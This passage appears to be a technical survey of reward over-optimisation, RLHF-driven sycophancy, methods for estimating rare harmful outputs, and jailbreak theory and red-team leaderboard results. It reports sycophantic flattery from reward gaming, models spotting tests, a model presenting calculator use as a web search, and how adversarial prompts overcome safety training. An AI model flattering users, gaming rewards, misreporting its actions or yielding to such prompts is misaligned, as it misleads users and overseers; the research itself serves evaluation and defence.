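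Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew with √(log M). This relationship explained about 95% to 99% of the variation, although plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments selected and reweighted sampled answers, without training a language model or using human raters. Like Gao's, their results concern average reward, and a model's average can improve even as one answer in a million gets worse.

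### When the errors have heavy tails

The KL penalty works only if extreme errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the sum of true value and error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, another model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, and its answers may be no better than the reference model's.

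Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. Raising that to once in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000,000 from 10^(−18) to one in a million also adds at least 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. The larger the error in the reward, the smaller the KL penalty for the same gain. In the second case, 999,999 of every million answers stay as they were.

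Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty instead raises true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. Two open reward models appeared light-tailed in most of their tests. The researchers also searched for token sequences that these models scored highly. Putting the best sequence they found in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and added less than 0.03 points of reward. That is good news for those models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

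If errors were both light-tailed and independent of true value, the decline that Gao's group observed should not have happened. Since the open reward models' errors looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that they are not independent of true value, because the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

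Other penalties handle heavy tails better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose using the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm. In the example with t = 1,000, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 6.9, compared with 0.013 for KL. They prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the learned reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails, and in their experiments the learned and gold rewards agreed better than under KL. The proof limits how far errors can inflate the reward, but it does not establish that the remaining reward reflects good answers.

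### When the judgments themselves are biased

More comparisons cannot correct an error that raters share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models' tendency to endorse a user's false belief. It proves that optimisation increases this behaviour on a prompt exactly when answers that agree with the user have a higher average of e^(r/β) than answers that correct the user, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough.

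To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions that each contained a user's mistake, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each question. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The researchers also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase. Like other explicit constraints in training, this penalty needs a reliable detector of the unwanted behaviour.

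OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The account describes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

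The checks beforehand did not stop the release. Offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had reacted well. The trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, so it largely repeated the kind of judgment used to create the new reward. The release finished on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

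A later, mostly harmless case shows that removing a bad reward may not remove its effects. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures unusually often because a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and that training spread these mentions to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions increased again in that model, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

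## How often rare harmful outputs appear, and how that is measured

Testers have to measure how often a finished model answers harmfully, because developers can't determine this from the training objective or the reward model. The rarer the harm, the more answers testers need to check.

### What a clean test can show

If each query independently has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, a million queries produce one harmful answer on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^1,000,000, or about 63%, and after three million queries it is 95%. The expected number and the chance of at least one are nearly equal only while both are small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example, but a footnote treats the two quantities as equal when the expected number is 1 and the chance of at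 least one is 0.63.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate when n tests find no harmful answer. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of finding none. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n. After ten thousand tests with no harmful answer, the limit is still about 300 harmful answers per million queries, and lowering it to one in a billion takes about three billion such tests. A single harmful answer among the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval that Nazeri and colleagues use gives a slightly higher limit of about 3.7/n when the tests find no harmful answer.

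### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests sample one or a few answers to each question. Angell's group took 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, worded plainly with no trick to get round a refusal. The group gave these requests to five small open models whose developers had trained them for safety, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1. Another model, fine-tuned as a judge, scored how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The group counted answers that scored 0.75 or above as harmful.

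| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are percentages of requests, so Llama-3.1-8B may have refused some of the requests in its 74% thousands of times and answered only once. A request with a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in the right-hand column, and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance. Requests missing from that column are therefore not necessarily safe.

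The two columns also differ in decoding temperature, which could explain some of the increase. But the count rose steadily with the number of samples for every model, so repeated sampling contributed too. Drawing more samples also changed the models' ranking. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when the group drew few samples, but more when it drew over 1,000. All five models are far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so the percentages do not apply to those chatbots.

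### How many flags are the judge's mistakes?

Errors by a judge that is right 99.99% of the time could produce most of these numbers. If the judge wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000, then 10,000 acceptable answers to a request have a 63% chance of containing at least one false flag. A perfectly safe model would therefore appear to answer 63% of requests harmfully at least once, which is almost exactly Qwen's result.

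Olmo's result suggests that the judge does better than that. Even if every flag on Olmo's answers was a mistake, the 17.9% of requests flagged would imply a false-positive rate of only about 2 in 100,000 answers. If the judge errs equally often on Llama-3.1-8B, mistakes alone would flag about 18% of its requests, so at least 68% must have received a truly harmful answer.

The assumption that the judge errs equally often on every model is weak, because a model that hedges gives the judge harder cases than one that flatly refuses. One Llama answer that scored 0.75 warned that the act was illegal and then listed general steps "for educational purposes". People could reasonably disagree about whether that helps a criminal. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, which can also include missing a harmful answer. Reading the flagged answers would settle much of this, since at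 2 errors in 100,000, the 3.13 million answers from one model would contain only about 60 false flags.

### Importance sampling

Three million answers per model is too many for routine testing. Angell's group reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They sample from an altered model that often gives harmful answers, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

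Let p(y) be the probability of an answer y in the model under test and q(y) its probability in the altered model. Each answer drawn from the altered model gets a weight of p(y)/q(y) if the judge finds it harmful, and 0 otherwise. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the harm probability, because a harmful answer that the altered model gives 5,000 times as often as the model under test gets a weight of only 1/5,000.

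Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered model makes every harmful answer 5,000 times more likely, so half its answers are harmful. Of 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 0.0002 (1/5,000). The estimate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, they would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

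The researchers build the altered model by comparing the original's average internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusal, and removing part of it from the activations makes the model refuse less. They can also blend the two models' token probabilities, or let the altered model write only the first few tokens and have the original finish. They run a search on a tenth of the requests to pick the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

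The altered model has to stay close to the original. If it favours harmful answers that the original would almost never give, nearly all the weights are close to zero and an occasional huge one dominates the average. If the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives, a few hundred samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error.

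The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, each tested on 20 leading questions, and it helped most when the behaviour was rarest.

Direct sampling is imprecise, though. If 10 of 10,000 sampled answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%. When the true rate is well below 1 in 10,000, direct sampling usually finds no harmful answers to check the estimates against, so very small estimates depend on the estimation method being right. That method also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders lack for most commercial models.

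### Innocent changes of wording

A probability of harm applies only to the exact wording of one prompt. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request that were not designed to get around the safety training. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests on biosecurity, which left 309.

Paraphrasing a request often changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice against foreigners, Phi-4's estimated harm probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful paraphrase. If users chose among these 26 wordings equally often, the average would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the original estimate.

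The highest of 25 estimates is often too high by chance, so the group checked the results by directly sampling 100 answers per prompt for 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst paraphrases. The figures were 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4.

This compares the original wording with the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical paraphrase has a smaller effect. Some paraphrases were also milder than the original, including one that left out the user's admission that they wanted to trick a company. But real users phrase requests in far more than 25 ways, even when they aren't trying to attack the model, and a test that uses one wording per request can misjudge the rate of harmful outputs by a factor of thousands.

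Testing many wordings of a request helps estimate the risk from untested ones. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to a test set and tried to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. If a share s of test prompts has a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that n new prompts include at least one above it is 1 − (1 − s)^n, which is 63% when s is 1% and n is 100. The predictions were close, but the random split put paraphrases of the same request on both sides, so the new prompts closely resembled the tested ones.

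### Proven lower bounds

Importance sampling can overestimate or underestimate the probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues instead compute a lower bound. For a fixed prompt, all possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the model supplies the exact probability of each branch. A search program explores part of this tree. When it reaches a partial answer that counts as harmful, it adds that answer's probability to a running total and stops exploring there. The total is a valid lower bound no matter how much of the tree remains unexplored.

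The program first searches answer beginnings that are fairly probable and whose internal activations point towards those of 64 harmful example answers and away from those of 64 harmless ones. If these criteria guide the search poorly, the bound is looser but still true. The bound involves no sampling error, so it holds with certainty for that model, prompt, definition of harm and decoding settings.

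In the two main experiments, the prompts asked for the ingredients of a dangerous chemical. At temperature 1.0, the proven minimum probability of a harmful answer was about 2 × 10^(−14) for Phi-4 and 4 × 10^(−7) for Llama-3.2-3B. Plain sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful answers, but that budget allowed only about 12 answers from Phi-4 and 70 from Llama. With so few answers, the upper limits were 26% for Phi-4 and 5% for Llama, so Phi-4's true probability of harm could lie anywhere between 2 × 10^(−14) and 26%.

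In two further experiments at temperature 1.0, plain sampling produced harmful answers 2.5% to 10% of the time, while the proven lower bounds were between 10^(−9) and 10^(−16). A tiny lower bound is therefore no evidence that a model is safe. Most of the experiments also defined harm crudely, counting any answer that contained a word from a short list, even if the word appeared in a warning.

Whether these numbers matter depends on how many people send the request. The table shows the expected number of harmful answers for a service that receives a billion queries a day, both if every query were that request and if only one in a million were.

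| Figure | Harm probability | All queries | One query in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, proven minimum (Nazeri and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10^(−14) | one in 120 years | one in 120 million years |
| Llama-3.2-3B, proven minimum (Nazeri and colleagues) | 4 × 10^(−7) | 400 a day | one in 7 years |
| Phi-4, original wording (Angell and colleagues) | 9.3 × 10^(−7) | 930 a day | one in 3 years |
| Phi-4, worst paraphrase (Angell and colleagues) | 0.19 | 190 million a day | 190 a day |
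| Upper limit after 10,000 clean tests | 3 × 10^(−4) | 300,000 a day | one in 3 days |

Phi-4's proven minimum would be negligible even at this scale, but Llama's would matter if the request were common. In the last column, which is closer to real traffic, the paraphrase that works one time in five outweighs everything else.

### Forecasting from a small test

Harm can be rare because a common prompt seldom produces it, or because the prompts that reliably produce it are rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the second case in tiny models with one to four layers. The models used greedy decoding, so the only randomness came from sampling the prompts, which were simple and artificial, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They looked for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

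Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion prompts through the model to measure how often rare outputs occurred, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling over prompts gave the best estimates, but it has to find prompts that produce the rare output, which may be very hard in a large model. They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, which doesn't require finding such a prompt. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

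Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed the problem in full-size chatbots. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, forecasts how dangerous the worst of many future queries will be:

1. Measure the harm probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert the ten highest into scores of −log(−log p), which rise with p.
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
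4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and read off the harm probability expected for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the share of cases above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises. The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a 10^(−8) chance of producing a harmful output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^(−4) chance. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^(−2) for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^(−1), or one in ten, for the worst of 100,000, even though no test query had a chance above 10^(−4).

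The researchers use the same line to calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send each query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one, because many small probabilities add up.

In the main experiments, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared the forecasts with the actual values for two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models before safety training. For the worst query in a set, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

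The average error across all settings was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that is less safe than it looks.

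Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, excluding paraphrases, because software can calculate that probability without sampling. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful information. The forecasts were much more accurate in that experiment, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

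The method assumes that test queries and future queries come from the same source. This was true in the experiments because one model wrote both sets. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change how they ask or attackers adapt to the model. They also did not forecast across more than three orders of magnitude, while a forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would span six. The line is fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky test set can change its slope.

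Another recent method works without access to a model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. They run a batch of random prompts, keep the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations of those prompts, and repeat. If each of the first three rounds keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the prompts in the fourth batch cross the final threshold, the estimated probability of the rare event is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

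This method gave estimates for commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from as few as 200 responses. So far it has covered only runaway length and endless repetition, which software can measure without a judge. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra's group warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Replaying real conversations

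A developer with millions of users can test a new model on real conversations instead of artificial prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Its software takes recent ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team repeats the check on real replies to see whether the forecast was right.

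The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed this use of their data. It is a rare public record of how often widely used models produce disallowed content. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 real replies.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
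| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Newer models were better in some categories and worse in others. Even the lowest rate for GPT-5.4, 3.7 in 100,000, would mean 37,000 replies in a billion. As with Angell's counts, these rates depend on the judge's labels. If the judge wrongly flagged a few harmless replies in every 100,000, those errors could account for most of the smallest figures.

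OpenAI's older tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. All four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism tests, while the rate in real conversations rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 12 of those cases, and the older tests did so in 7.

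OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It did better mainly where rates changed a lot. The largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

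Realistic conversations also reduce the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. People outside OpenAI can use WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, though forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

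Like any other sampling, however, simulation can miss harms that are rare relative to the number of messages sampled. OpenAI writes that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce 5,000 cases in a billion messages. To catch rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for that afterwards, as in importance sampling. This would still miss failures that arise only when a new feature or tool leads people to use the model in new ways.

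Unknown kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to find, because nobody has written a check for them. The team searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds and found none. They assumed that their search would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. If so, finding none rules out only new kinds that occur more than about 29 times per million replies.

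## How prompts change the odds, and what adversaries can do with that

A harm rate measured over many prompts is an average, but someone who wants a harmful answer can choose the prompt. An adversarial prompt, often called a jailbreak, is an input chosen to make a model do what its training discourages.

### Why a low average does not protect every prompt

A language model has a separate output distribution for each prompt, so changing the prompt changes the probability of each answer. An average over real traffic weights each prompt by how often people send it. If the average harm probability is one in a million, a prompt that makes up 1% of the traffic can have a harm probability of at most 1 in 10,000, because anything higher would by itself push the average above one in a million. A prompt that makes up one query in a million, or fewer, could produce harm every time. An attacker's prompt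 is usually new, so it was absent from the earlier traffic and the average puts no limit on its harm probability.

Training has the same gap, because a prompt outside the training sample doesn't affect the training score. In tests by Angell's group, innocent rewording alone changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, and an attacker looks for the wording that works best. Once a prompt works, the attacker can send it again or share it.

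### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, calculate how long a prompt needs to be to overcome a model's training. They write the probability that the model gives to a text, before anyone prompts it, as a mixture of a badly behaved and a well-behaved component:

P(text) = w × P_bad(text) + (1 − w) × P_good(text)

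It is as if the model drew lots at the start between two writers, picked the bad one with probability w, and let the same writer continue to the end. Any text already on the page is evidence about which writer is at work. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after a prompt are

w/(1 − w) × P_bad(prompt)/P_good(prompt)

Text that the bad component would be much more likely to write therefore shifts the model towards that component. The distinguishability, d, measures how fast this happens. If the prompt consists of sentences drawn from the bad component, each sentence adds more than d, on average, to the log-odds of that component, which multiplies the odds by roughly e^d or more.

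Wolf's group score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number g, whatever the prompt. Their Theorem 1 then guarantees that, for any tolerance ε above zero, some prompt of

(log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)/d

sentences brings the whole model's average score below g + ε. The logarithms are natural, and the log 4 is a small allowance from the proof.

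Take log 1/w = 24 and d = 10, which lie within the ranges that the group estimated for Llama models. The bad component then starts with a share of about 1 in 26 billion, and each sentence multiplies its odds by about 22,000:

1. After one sentence, the odds are about 1 to 1.2 million.
2. After two sentences, they are about 1 to 55.
3. After three sentences, they are about 400 to 1 in favour of the bad component.

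With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a length of 2.8 sentences. The length grows with the logarithm of 1/w, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence. Over the full estimated ranges (18 to 30 for log 1/w, and 5 to 20 for d), the sufficient length runs from 1.1 to 6.7 sentences.

Under somewhat stronger conditions, Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common protections. Developers often put instructions to behave well before the user's text, and the adversarial prompt then has to be longer in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. If the system samples n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the prompt length that suffices grows by (log n)/d, which is 0.7 of a sentence for n = 1,000 and d = 10. Greedy decoding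 and top-p sampling do not help, because the prompt shifts the whole distribution, not just its rare tail.

### What the theorem requires

Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, but their proof also requires the model to have a lasting bad component. If a model ignores its prompt and independently makes each sentence harmful with a probability of one in a million, harm is always possible, yet no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no such component. Ten harmful sentences in a row have a probability of 10^(−60), so a component that wrote only harmful sentences could have at most that weight. The limit shrinks towards zero for longer runs, so the weight must be zero.

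The two components must also remain distinguishable as the text grows. If the first sentence added 10 to the logarithm of the odds, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the total would never reach 20. A bad component that started at log 1/w = 24 would then never get past odds of about 1 to 55, however long the prompt. Wolf's group show that if the additions shrink more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/√n after n sentences, the attack needs a longer prompt but still works.

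The proof assumes that the bad component behaves badly after every prompt, which is stricter than necessary. A model that continues an abusive text with more abuse might well turn polite when the subject changes to cooking. But the proof needs the assumption just for the adversarial prompt, so the component only has to keep behaving badly after the kind of text it would write.

A larger limitation is that the theorem establishes that a prompt exists without showing how hard it is to find. The proof draws the prompt from the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long texts from that component would work, so an attacker would not need one special string, but this helps only someone who has a good imitation of the component. However, the formula gives a sufficient length, not a minimum, so much shorter prompts may also work.

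To test the theory, the group fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with RLHF, to write disagreeable statements, and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. As they fed the original chat model longer texts from this copy, its output distribution moved towards the copy's. A curve fitted to the first sentences predicted a tipping point at about three sentences, close to where the model's behaviour changed. The developer's default instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

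These experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for the numbers. One experiment used the unmodified chat model as the good component, which had to remain distinguishable from the bad copy. Another used it as the whole mixture, which had to converge on that copy. The model cannot be both, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the true components. They also scored single sentences expressing attitudes, such as disagreeableness or opposition to immigration. Getting a model to write long and accurate instructions for something dangerous may be much harder.

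In the same experiments, the fitted value of d was about five times as large for the RLHF model as for a model without safety training, on both behaviours tested. This led to the conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. If RLHF cut w from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised d from 2 to 10, the sufficient prompt length at ε = 0.1 would fall from 5.3 sentences to 2.4.

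Wolf and colleagues do not settle whether this conjecture is true, and two behaviours are weak evidence for it. Even if it is true, RLHF would not necessarily make a model easier to misuse overall, because a model without it behaves badly with little prompting.

### A statistical argument without a bad component

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that jailbreaks are unavoidable under different assumptions. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on baking a cake, and the wording around it. The attacker may change only the wording. For a harmful concept, some answers are harmful and others, including refusals, are safe. A jailbreak succeeds if it raises the total probability of the harmful answers to at least a threshold p. At p = 1%, an attacker who just reaches the threshold needs about 100 tries on average to get one harmful answer.

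Two assumptions carry much of the argument. Safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and rewording can move the model's answer probabilities a certain distance towards the harmful region. Su and colleagues then prove that the chance of a jailbreak is at least

1 − c × (1 − Φ(a))

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, and a rises with the attacker's reach and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. The factor c measures how densely training concentrates models in the region that the attacker cannot push over the threshold, compared with an even spread over all possible answer probabilities. The chance refers to the models that training might produce, so it is not the success rate of one attempt.

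If a = 2, then Φ(a) is about 97.7%. With c = 1, the guaranteed minimum chance of a jailbreak is also 97.7%, and with c = 10 it is 77%. With c = 50, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Since safety training is meant to make c large, the guarantee is weakest for the best-trained models. Su and colleagues reply that harmful answers to a dangerous question vastly outnumber any set of safe answers that people could write. That is probably true, but a model can still put 99.99% of its probability on one short refusal.

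Su's group blame the KL penalty for the survival of harmful answers, so they changed it for harmful prompts. The new penalty compares the trained model's answers to a harmful prompt with the reference model's answers to the same prompt plus a reminder to follow ethical standards, rather than to the prompt alone.

They tested the change with DPO on 100 harmful requests. A model trained with ordinary DPO answered none of them when asked directly, but ten kinds of attack succeeded 31% of the time on average, and the best succeeded 61% of the time. With the modified penalty, the average fell to 23% and the best attack to 53%, while the score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The models used greedy decoding, so the attacks worked by changing which answer was most likely, not through a lucky draw of tokens.

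### Why safety training misses some prompts

Neither theorem explains why a particular prompt works on a particular model. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two explanations: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. On most prompts, these aims do not conflict, or the chatbot refuses. But a prompt can strengthen the influence of aims other than refusal until the chatbot complies with a harmful request. A single reward score allows this trade-off. If following an instruction adds 4 points and the harm in the answer subtracts 3, the harmful answer gains 1 point overall, even though the reward model detected the harm.

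Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns to understand text from trillions of tokens but learns to refuse from far fewer examples. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Fluri's hypothetical chatbot, which refuses requests written in ordinary text but not in an odd style, is an example.

Fixing competing objectives calls for a firmer order of priority among them, while fixing mismatched generalisation calls for safety training on a much wider range of inputs. Wei and colleagues doubt that making models larger will solve either problem without such changes. A larger model may be able to handle more kinds of input than its safety training covers, so they argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

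### What it costs to break current models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested how well four leading models resisted known kinds of attack. The team assembled 1,000 attacks at random from common building blocks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The harmful requests covered biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five areas.

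| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost estimates apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. For the two models that withstood the attacks, $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, and a universal jailbreak of this kind may not exist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, cautions that these models were shown to resist only the attacks in the test, and that FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out.

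None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, but by the usual formula for such results, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 of them could in principle be universal jailbreaks, although the expert's 500 failures make such a high number less likely. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and these are often more powerful.

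A model that "held" may still have given harmful answers, because an attack that worked on half the requests would not have met the 75% threshold. In preliminary runs on two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, attacks succeeded, but rarely.

The automated judges make the threshold even stricter. Compared with human labels on 600 attempts, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would score only about 76%, barely enough to count. In biology, where the judges missed 33% of successes, it would score 67% and fall below the threshold. The misses cannot be quite that even, since ten of the expert's attacks on the earlier Grok 4.3 passed the threshold in biology. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted, but find no sign that this changes the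 ranking of the models.

Another FAR.AI test shows how little direct requests can reveal about a model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with openly available weights, blocked every harmful request made directly. Under three simple attacks, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare. The model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under attack, so its harmful answers were not noticeably less competent.

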